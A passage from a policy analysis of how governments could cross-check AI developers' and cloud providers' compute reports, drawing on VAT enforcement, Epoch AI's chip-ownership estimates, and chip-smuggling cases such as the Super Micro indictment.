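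California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and, as amended, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires regular reports of chip-hours, and both rely on developers to recognise that they have crossed the compute threshold. A cloud provider could check that judgement against its billing records, but neither law requires it to.

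The thresholds differ so much that the reports would often concern different companies. A developer that rented 758 H100s, just enough to cross the BIS threshold, and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take a little over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. A Chinese developer's data centre could therefore need a BIS licence long before the developer trained anything that European or Californian law would cover.

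Outside auditors may eventually see more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US government's new term for AI), a voluntary agreement of September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, and nothing yet indicates that auditors will have to check compute or share their findings with each other.

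The list includes several buyers and sellers in the same supply chain. Anthropic rents compute from Google and SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, so their auditors could compare the sellers' bills with Anthropic's purchase records. OpenAI's main compute providers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and none of them is among the six companies.

### The American order that covered both sides

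The United States came closest to collecting reports from both developers and cloud providers in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It called for developers to report on training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, and cloud providers were to tell the government when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

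In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and file reports. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from AI developers and owners of computing clusters. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described the cloud rule as a proposal that December. Neither proposal had become final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on AI on 20 January 2025.

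Even if both rules had taken effect, few training runs would have produced two reports. An American developer renting from an American cloud provider would have reported its own run, but the provider would not have, because its duty covered only foreign customers. For a foreign developer, the provider might have been the only one to report. The drafters wanted to learn about domestic models and foreign customers, not to build a cross-check.

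The cluster reports would still have been useful, because they set an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have done. The order's threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. At full speed for 90 days, such a cluster would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the reporting threshold for a training run. If the owner reported the cluster and nobody reported a large run, BIS would have known which cluster to ask about.

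The November 2026 rule brings back some of the cloud proposal's customer checks, at a threshold about 67 times lower than the order's threshold for clusters. It is meant to keep advanced compute from companies in embargoed countries, so it again does little to verify what an American developer reports about itself.

### Compute in tax returns and company accounts

Where a VAT applies, tax authorities already hold matching records of many compute purchases. Suppose a French developer rents ten million chip-hours from an Irish cloud provider for €20 million. The provider charges no Irish VAT, but it lists the sale under the developer's VAT number in a periodic statement to the Irish tax authority. The developer declares the purchase and accounts for the VAT in France under the reverse charge. EU countries share the statements, so French officials can check whether the developer declared the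 €20 million.

The total on an EU invoice for computing services doesn't show how many chips the customer used. The invoice has to describe the service and how much of it the seller supplied, but it need not identify chips by serial number or separate training from serving. A €20 million bill could pay for older chips for a long time or newer ones for a few weeks. A regulator could roughly estimate the chip-hours by dividing the bill by the market price of a chip-hour, but a large customer may have negotiated an undisclosed discount, which would make the estimate too low.

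The biggest gap is geographical, because the United States has no VAT. When an American developer rents compute from an American cloud provider, neither company files a VAT return. Both declare income and deduct costs for corporate tax, but the IRS doesn't routinely receive a list of each company's customers and suppliers, as Ecuador's tax authority does.

Tax secrecy is the other obstacle. US law forbids the IRS to disclose tax returns except for purposes that Congress has listed, and checking AI developers' compute reports is not one of them. EU rules also limit how member states can use the VAT information they exchange. An AI regulator therefore can't simply ask the tax authority for a developer's cloud bills. It could ask the developer for copies or for consent to see the returns, but a company hiding compute would presumably refuse unless the law required it to comply. Legislators could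 create an exception for AI regulators, but this would somewhat reduce the confidence of taxpayers who expect only tax officials to read their returns.

Company accounts are public and checked by outside auditors, but they contain little detail about chips because firms report spending in broad categories. Amazon's capital spending, for example, includes warehouses as well as data centres. Nvidia has disclosed that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia didn't give the company's name or the amount in the filing, but Epoch AI concludes that the company is very likely OpenAI, which uses the same phrase to describe itself.

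### Epoch AI's attempt to join the records

Epoch AI has used such partial information to estimate how many AI chips companies have sold, who owns them, and how much compute the leading developers use. It starts with the chip companies' revenue, average prices and published sales volumes. It estimates by this method that Nvidia had sold chips equivalent to more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025.

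Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by comparing evidence from the seller with evidence from buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated that Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI then checks whether these shares are plausible given what the buyers say they spent.

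A cross-check against Meta's accounts exposed a probable error in Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue, which was based largely on seller-side data. If that share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That seemed unlikely while Meta was rapidly increasing its spending, presumably because of AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%.

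Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that year. Omdia, a market research firm, later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan, and Epoch AI, unlike a regulator, could not ask it how many chips it bought. Nobody outside the companies can therefore tell how much of the difference was a change of plan and how much was an error by Omdia.

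Epoch AI estimates developers' use of compute separately. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity was an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined this figure with the power consumption of the chips Nvidia was selling and arrived at 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It got 1.64 million when it started instead from reports that OpenAI had spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute during the year.

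The agreement is encouraging, but the power and spending figures both describe OpenAI's side of the transaction, and neither comes from Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave reporting what they supplied. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when spending implied 506,000 H100 equivalents and power implied 384,000. Epoch AI considers those results reasonably consistent given the uncertainty. It prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity, while annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

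The figures for Anthropic are less consistent. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% as much as OpenAI, yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google. The memo could also be wrong, since it came from a competitor. Epoch AI looked at a third source, Amazon's data centres for Anthropic, and found it consistent with its overall estimate of more than a million H100 equivalents. An authority with Amazon's and Google's bills could quickly settle the question.

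When a cloud provider sells access to a developer's model, the compute could be counted as either company's. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, but OpenAI did not pay for it when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting and thinks the choice could change its estimates by around 10% to 25%. A reporting law would have to define whose compute this is, or both companies could file honest reports that were not comparable.

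Epoch AI's reconciliation can show roughly how much compute the largest companies hold, and it would probably reveal if a developer publicly claimed only a small fraction of its real capacity. It would be of little use for enforcing the November 2026 rule, because the range for OpenAI alone is 940,000 H100 equivalents wide, more than a thousand times the BIS threshold of 758. An export-control agency most needs to identify smaller owners and holders of smuggled chips, but Epoch AI groups the smaller owners' chips under "Other" without a full breakdown and doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

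The estimates also depend on companies continuing to disclose information they could withhold. Nvidia gave its largest customers' share of revenue for most quarters of 2025, but not for the quarter ending in October. A reporting law could require that figure every quarter, along with the customers' names.

### The reports at each link

The table sets the main reports side by side. "Company accounts" means published totals that don't identify individual transactions.

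| Link | Seller's report | Buyer's report | Shared identifier | Same authority? | Comparison made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory to designer | Attestations and reports to BIS | Company accounts | No common public one | No | None announced |
| Exporter to a Data Center Validated End User | US export declaration, if the chips leave from the US | Half-yearly report to BIS | The data centre's BIS approval | Yes, BIS can see both | Possible, but none announced |
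| Exporter to a US-headquartered buyer in the five countries | Report to BIS, on Morrison Foerster's reading | Import declaration to local customs | No common one | No | None announced; Malaysia has asked for importers' names |
| Chip seller to cloud provider within the US | Company accounts | Company accounts | None | No | Only outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's |
| Cloud provider to developer within the EU | VAT invoice and, across borders, a sales statement | VAT return; compute documentation for the AI Office on request | VAT number, for the payment only | Tax authorities for the payment; no one for the compute | Tax authorities can compare payments, not chip-hours |
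| Cloud provider to developer within the US | Company accounts; internal customer checks | Safety and incident reports to California, without chip-hours | None | No | Only outside estimates |
| Developer to business customer within the EU | VAT invoice | VAT return | VAT number, for the payment only | Tax authorities | Tax authorities can compare payments, not tokens |

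## Which of these evasion patterns appear in the AI chip and cloud trade?

Several of the tax frauds already have counterparts in the AI trade, while others remain hypothetical. Almost all the evidence comes from US export controls, because no other rule on compute has been in force long enough, with heavy enough penalties, to produce criminal cases.

| Tax pattern | Nearest AI counterpart | State of the evidence, December 2026 |
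|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller keep a sale off the books | Shippers declare AI servers as something else | Documented in customs seizures |
| A fake firm supplies false invoices | False records of who will use the servers, backed by staged inventory | One guilty plea; allegations against two other men |
| A trader charges VAT and disappears | A company buys chips in its own name and passes them on | Documented in one small case; alleged in much larger ones |
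| Assets fall outside the reporting rules | Chinese companies rent chips in third countries | Documented, and largely legal until November 2026 |
| Firms split activity to stay below a threshold | A customer divides its work among cloud providers | Only conceivable |

### Servers declared as something else

In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers containing AI chips, worth RM52.9 million, at Kuala Lumpur airport. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October, with the shipment labelled as electric components. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. Malaysia has required a permit for such exports since 2025.

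A shop and its customer sometimes collude to hide a sale from the tax authority, but a Chinese importer has less reason to hide a server, because China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the United States has restricted. Chinese customs records can therefore reveal shipments that an exporter didn't report. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

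Gaps in trade statistics can have causes other than smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where the server was shipped. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may freely sell to China.

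Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still think many of the machines were AI servers. Those from Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server costs. This is good evidence of what was shipped, but weaker evidence that the trade was illegal, because the United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China since December 2025, and some of those chips could be in the 2026 figures.

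### The Super Micro indictment

The largest American chip-smuggling case involved real servers, but prosecutors say the paperwork named the wrong user. This differs from an invoice mill, which sells paperwork for goods that never existed.

In March 2026, the United States charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which alleges that Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, and that the company then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors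 say at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The defendants and the company's executives allegedly created false records to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff. They also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Super Micro audited the stock in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were later set out, with serial-number stickers attached, for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection.

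Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The accusations against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Liaw denies the charges, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the indictment became public.

If the allegations are true, comparing the two companies' reports would not have exposed the scheme, because Super Micro would have reported selling the servers and the company would have reported receiving them, with the same serial numbers. Even a visitor who counted the boxes might have found the right number.

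Prosecutors say the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm, and notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity when Thailand had only a few hundred. Pakistan's tax authority stopped fake VAT credits with a similar check, testing whether the supply chain behind an invoice was plausible.

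The Super Micro case also weakens the argument that collusion is mainly a danger in small firms, where fewer employees could report it. The company is listed and has a compliance team, and one of the accused sat on its board. A seller's report provides little independent evidence if the people arranging the sale are working with the buyer.

### Companies that buy chips and pass them on

The buyer in the Super Micro case resembles a missing trader, because it stands between a sale that looks honest and a hidden one. But a missing trader has to disappear before the bill arrives for the VAT it never pays. A chip buyer makes its money from the resale instead, so it does better by staying in business and ordering more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that smuggled chips can fetch 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, a broker sold about 2,000 chips, which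 had cost roughly $50 million, for $103 million.

The best-documented case on Epoch AI's list is fairly small. It involves Hao Global and 1,776 H100s, which are believed, based on a plea deal, to have reached China. A larger case in Singapore involves about 10,000 chips worth $250 million. In that case, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

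Import records, Nvidia's count and data centres' statements conflict in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, and the public still can't tell which is right. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company at the US government's request. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Grunewald also cites a report that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

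### Renting chips in third countries

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without smuggling any. Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia was also checking reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in local data centres and take them home.

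This resembles the gap in the Common Reporting Standard, which covers offshore bank accounts but not houses. A government could have received only accurate reports and matched every chip export to the right importer, and still not known that the computing power went to a Chinese customer, because nobody had to report the rental.

The gap was probably large. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of global compute at just over 5%, but that figure excludes both kinds of chips.

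The November 2026 rule narrowed the gap by requiring licences for many of these arrangements. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold, which suggests the rule is already costly for the operators. It is too early to know whether their tenants will give up the compute or look for it elsewhere.

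### Dividing work among providers

A customer could try to stay below the new threshold by dividing its work among unconnected providers, much as some businesses split up to avoid VAT registration. No cases are known, but the threshold only took effect on 19 November, so this is very weak evidence about how common splitting will become.

A company could more easily split up many small experiments, or the work of answering users' questions, than the training of one large model. Chips training a large model have to exchange data constantly, which is slow between unconnected data centres.

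Chip sales hint at how a size limit might affect behaviour. One broker's order, for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, was reportedly large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff. A buyer who knew this would have a reason to place smaller orders. Many sellers in China dealt in only dozens of chips at a time, but they may have been unable to get more.

BIS could look for customers bunching just below the threshold, as fake invoices did in Ecuador, but only if providers had to send it their customer lists.

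### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang long said there was no evidence of chip diversion. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told lawmakers the opposite: "It's happening. It's a fact" (Quartz). The dispute is now mostly about scale. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, but outside estimates are much higher.

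*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gave an early estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI extended the work to 2025. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 2026) gave a figure from SemiAnalysis's model of the chip industry.

| Source | Published | Chips smuggled in | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
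| Grunewald and Fist | June 2025 | 2024 | About 140,000 chips; range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Extrapolation from reported cases |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents; 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million | Blend of alleged diversions and estimated resales in China |
| Patel and colleagues | November 2026 | Presumably up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Private model of where chips are made and where they go |

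The estimates look further apart than they are because they cover different periods and use different units. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, fairly close to Grunewald and Fist's 140,000. The 1.5 gigawatts could mean up to 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The real number may be lower, because that allows only one kilowatt per chip, which is probably too little for Nvidia's newest models once servers and cooling are included.

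The agreement between the first two estimates is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI borrowed part of Grunewald and Fist's method, so it may have repeated any mistake they made about the resale market.

The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI started from public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, allowed for some of them to be false, and scaled up for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted compute had been detected, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion, so its estimate isn't independent evidence that chip smuggling is as hard to detect as tax evasion.

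Epoch AI also made an estimate from the buyers' side, multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The two estimates overlap, but that is to be expected when the inputs are this uncertain.

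SemiAnalysis uses a different comparison, and has consistently found more chips leaving the countries that make them than it can locate in data centres outside China. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. Suppose factories shipped 30 gigawatts of chips and analysts found 28.5. If they had overlooked only 3% of the data centres outside China, that would explain more than half of the missing 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis sells access to the full model, so outsiders can't easily check how large its errors are.

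New allegations can also quickly change estimates of the scale of smuggling. In November 2026, Grunewald cited a report, based on two people's accounts, that about 240,000 banned chips had moved into China through orders one executive helped arrange. That is more than the total on Epoch AI's April list, though some chips may be counted in both.

The 660,000 figure is a reasonable central estimate for the end of 2025, but the range matters more than the median. At 660,000, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's. An export-control agency would consider that a serious failure, while a regulator that only wanted to measure the world's total compute could almost ignore it.

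### What is easier and harder than in tax

Chips are in some ways easier to police than invoices. A smuggler can't make an H100 the way an invoice mill makes up purchases. A few companies make the chips and give them serial numbers, so a chip missing from one place must be somewhere else. Those companies can also cut off supply, while tax authorities have no single supplier they can ask to stop invoice fraud. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

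Large numbers of chips also need large buildings and a lot of electricity, which is why the Bangkok firm's purchases looked implausible. These requirements help investigators much less once the chips reach China, because Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate there. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia.

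C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. They left evidence of their purchases in Chinese government records, whereas a VAT fraudster usually has to hide from the government at home. Those records helped C4ADS, but China could stop publishing them.

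Each transaction involves much more money than in most invoice fraud. One top AI server can cost $400,000, the face value of 80 fake Ecuadorian invoices of $5,000 each. An authority therefore has fewer transactions to check, but smugglers can afford more elaborate deception. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported cases were probably more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

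Small resellers remain the hardest part of the chain to follow. C4ADS found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million, or less than $270,000 each on average. Nvidia and the server builders generally aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which the developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, whose supplier was part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings.

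For these reasons, cross-checks should work better for a data centre with tens of thousands of chips than for a reseller with two servers.

### What smuggling reveals about domestic developers

These cases are only weak evidence about how an American developer would report its own compute. A smuggler's customer can't lawfully obtain the chips, so an honest report would end the transaction, whereas an American developer can buy the same chips legally and has no need to hide the purchase. The developer might be tempted to leave out some of its capacity or misdescribe a training run, but only if an accurate report would bring extra obligations or reveal something valuable to a competitor.

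The developer would also have more to lose, because it has offices, employees and assets within reach of American courts, while many of the buyers in the smuggling cases are in China. Regulators can also easily identify the companies that own most compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's total.

Staged inventories and insider involvement could occur anywhere, so the Super Micro case is still a useful warning. But the Ecuadorian firms that corrected their revenue and then raised their reported costs are probably a better guide to how a domestic developer would behave. A developer could also admit what others had reported and change the figures that nobody else could check.

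## What would make AI companies want accurate reports from one another?

A developer that wants to leave a training run out of its reports usually needs its cloud provider to leave it out too, because the provider has billing records for the run. The two companies will agree to do this if it earns them more in total than they expect it to cost. A regulator can raise that cost with audits and fines. It can also reward accurate reports directly, as VAT does with the input credit. No compute rule fully does this yet, and nobody has tested the alternatives on AI companies, so we can only infer how they would respond.

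### When joint omission pays

Let *B* be what the buyer gains if neither company reports a transaction, and *S* what the seller gains. Let *R* be the value of any benefit they lose by not reporting, *p* the chance of detection, and *F* the sum of the two companies' penalties. If they care only about the average outcome, joint omission pays when

*B* + *S* > *R* + *p* × *F*

The buyer's and seller's gains are added together because the companies can share them. If the buyer gains a lot from silence and the seller loses a little, the buyer can compensate the seller through the price of the next contract. To keep both honest, the chance of detection must be at least (*B* + *S* − *R*) ÷ *F*. The smaller this number is, the less auditing a rule needs, so it is a rough measure of how self-enforcing the rule is.

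In the worked chain, the chip seller charges the server builder 100 plus 20 of VAT. If neither firm reports the sale, the seller saves 20 of tax and the builder loses 20 of credit. The test becomes 20 > 20 + *p* × *F*, which is false even if nobody ever checks.

That result depends on the buyer being able to use the credit. A cloud provider that hides its own sale to a household has no VAT bill to set its 30 of credit against, and claiming a refund could expose it to an audit. Pomeranz notes that few firms in Chile claimed refunds, partly because a claim triggered an automatic audit. *R* therefore falls from 30 to almost nothing. The server builder still saves 30 by hiding its sale to the provider, so only expected penalties above 30 would stop the two firms from hiding it.

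Miceli (2020), in *VAT Compliance Incentives*, models the last sale in a chain as a game in which the seller and the consumer form a coalition against the tax authority. The seller also owes income tax on its profit. At the rates in Miceli's Italian example, 24% for income tax and 22% for VAT, a seller that buys goods for 60 and sells them for 100 pays 9.6 of income tax if it declares the sale. If it hides the sale and can't deduct the cost of the goods elsewhere, it avoids the income tax but has to absorb the 13.2 of VAT it paid on them, which leaves it 3.6 worse off. Miceli finds that even with no audits, a seller in this position prefers to declare once its costs exceed 52% of the price.

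But the customer saves 22 by avoiding the VAT, so the pair still gains 18.4 by not reporting the sale, and the customer can persuade the seller to go along by paying a slightly higher price. Miceli proposes letting the customer deduct the invoice from taxable income, which may make the customer want an invoice even when the seller would rather not issue one. In this example, the deduction would have to be worth more than 18.4 to the customer. At 18.4, the government would collect 31.6 in VAT and income tax, give back 18.4, and keep 13.2, the same amount as if the pair had evaded.

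In the model, without audits or penalties, the government loses whatever the two reporting parties gain by complying. A finance ministry therefore can't make money by paying for honest reports unless the risk of a penalty also motivates them to comply. An AI regulator can still find accurate reports worth paying for, because it mainly wants information.

### A developer and its cloud provider

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by concealing a training run, because reporting it would trigger an outside evaluation and delay the launch. Its cloud provider would gain $5 million by helping to conceal the run and so keeping the developer as a customer. Each would face a $100 million penalty if caught, and the chance of detection is 10%.

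| Case, $ million | Gain from silence | Benefit lost | Expected penalties | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 25 | 0 | 20 | Yes, by 5 |
| Reporting also brings a benefit worth 10 | 25 | 10 | 20 | No, it costs 5 |
| The same, but the provider could pay only 10 of its 100 penalty | 25 | 10 | 11 | Yes, by 4 |

With penalties alone, a provider considering only its own interests would refuse to stay silent, because it gains 5 and expects to lose 10. But the developer expects to come out 10 ahead, so it can offer the provider between 5 and 10 for its silence, perhaps through a higher price per chip-hour. Adding a reporting benefit worth 10 would leave the two companies no joint gain to share.

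The regulator would have to catch at least 12.5% of such omissions without the benefit, but only 7.5% with it. If the benefit were worth 25, companies would gain nothing from these omissions even if nobody checked. The last row of the table shows the limits of fining small companies. A reseller with few assets can ignore most of a $100 million fine, and raising the fine to $500 million wouldn't deter it any further.

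The benefit also has to shrink with every chip-hour the companies leave out. A VAT credit does this automatically. If a regulator instead gave a fixed benefit to any company that filed a report, the developer could report nine training runs, collect the full benefit and hide the tenth run, for which *R* would be zero.

Penalties on individuals could help where the people who arrange an omission would not pay the company's fine. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites the model of Crocker and Slemrod (2005), who concluded that penalties on managers reduce corporate tax evasion more effectively than penalties on shareholders.

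### Secrets in a large company

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez mainly try to explain why large firms evade so little tax when audits are rare and fines are low. In their model, a firm and its workers must report the same wages to the government. If everyone could promise never to talk, they would all report zero and pay no tax. But the firm needs accurate records to run its business, many employees see them, and each has a small chance ε of revealing them after a quarrel, out of conscience or by mistake. With *N* informed employees, the chance that at least one reveals the records is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

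If 500 informed employees each have a 0.1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. In the worked case, that would raise expected penalties to about $79 million, more than three times the gain from silence. The regulator needed a 12.5% chance of detection, which 134 informed employees would provide. For an ordinary tax with a fine of half the evaded amount, the chance of detection has to reach two thirds, which would take about 1,100 informed employees.

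The formula assumes employees decide independently, and they probably don't. People in one company work under the same confidentiality agreements, may own the same shares, and see what happens to the first colleague who complains. Suppose nobody would ever talk at nine companies out of ten, and each employee at the tenth has a 1% chance of talking. The average chance per employee is still 0.1%, but with 500 informed employees at each company, the chance of a leak at a randomly chosen one is only about 10%. A company that knows its staff are loyal can also ignore the average when deciding whether to cheat.

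The number of employees who could recognize a false report may also be much smaller than it looks. Hundreds of engineers could know that a training run used ten million chip-hours without knowing that the company reported six million to the regulator. A worker who gets a copy of the employer's wage report can check it. A regulator could create a similar check by requiring the company to show its compute report to the engineers who ran the job, or by requiring one of them to sign it.

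Kleven, Kreiner and Saez also consider a firm that hides some wages and tells only the employees who earn them. Such a firm does best by hiding the wages of a few highly paid people, and as it grows, the hidden share of its wage bill shrinks towards zero. This result is less reassuring for compute, because one contract known to a handful of people could cover most of what a company buys. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite illegal tax shelters as a real example of large savings that only a few key accountants understand. The allegations against three men affiliated with Super Micro fit that pattern better than the example of 500 informed employees does.

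Random tax audits in Denmark found much less evasion in firms with more employees, and the Norwegian workplace visits had larger effects in smaller firms. Both patterns are consistent with the model, but large firms differ from small ones in many other ways.

A company's size also affects how honestly others in its supply chain report. According to Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, a small supplier can't evade VAT if there is a large business further down the chain, because the large business won't take part in the evasion. A small chip reseller that supplies a large cloud provider is therefore less likely to misreport than one that sells only to other small firms, even if the two resellers are equally dishonest.

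### What could replace the input credit?

A good substitute would grow with the amount of compute a company accurately reports, and would make the buyer and seller want different figures.

| Substitute | Who wants a high figure | Who wants a low figure | False claims it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences or chip access tied to matched reports | A buyer whose next order depends on chips accounted for | A buyer that would cross a threshold | Any false figure both companies agree on; listing chips that have gone |
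| Legal safe harbour | The provider, which wants every customer covered | A customer for whom the report brings duties | Paperwork that only looks thorough |
| Tax deduction for documented compute | The buyer | The seller, which owes tax on the revenue | Inflated bills |
| Tradable compute permits | A company setting its baseline, or a provider passing the duty to a customer | Whoever must surrender permits | Split or relabelled workloads |
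| Compute or token tax with credits | The buyer, which claims the credit | The seller, which owes the tax | Credits and refunds for fictitious compute |
| Seller liability for unexplained chips | The seller, which needs receipts | The buyer, which takes over the liability | Receipts from shell companies; false scrapping |
| Leniency | The company that confesses, if it can blame its partner | The partner | Confessions that shift the blame |
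| Whistleblower rewards | The employee, whose reward grows with the omission | The employer | Exaggerated or staged violations |

### Access to chips and legal protection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on joining an oversight scheme for the most advanced models. Because these chips are scarce, this could be a strong incentive to join. A regulator could apply the same incentive to cross-checking by delaying a cloud provider's next chip order until its reports on the previous order matched its suppliers' reports.

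The November 2026 exemption for US-headquartered buyers in five countries already makes access depend on a report. But a rule written to keep compute from restricted companies is unlikely to also produce good matching reports.

If matching reports are rewarded, two companies can earn the reward by agreeing on a false number. For example, a provider and a developer could both report six million chip-hours when the true figure is ten million. A regulator could instead tie the size of a buyer's next order to the number of chips it can account for. That would give the buyer a reason to report every chip it has, but also to claim some it has already sold. The incentive would weaken once chips became plentiful, and it would have little effect on a company that didn't need any more.

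A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company won't be liable if it takes certain steps. It could protect a cloud provider from prosecution for a customer's lie if the provider had obtained the customer's report, compared it with its own records and followed up any difference. The provider would then want complete reports, even from customers who would rather say less.

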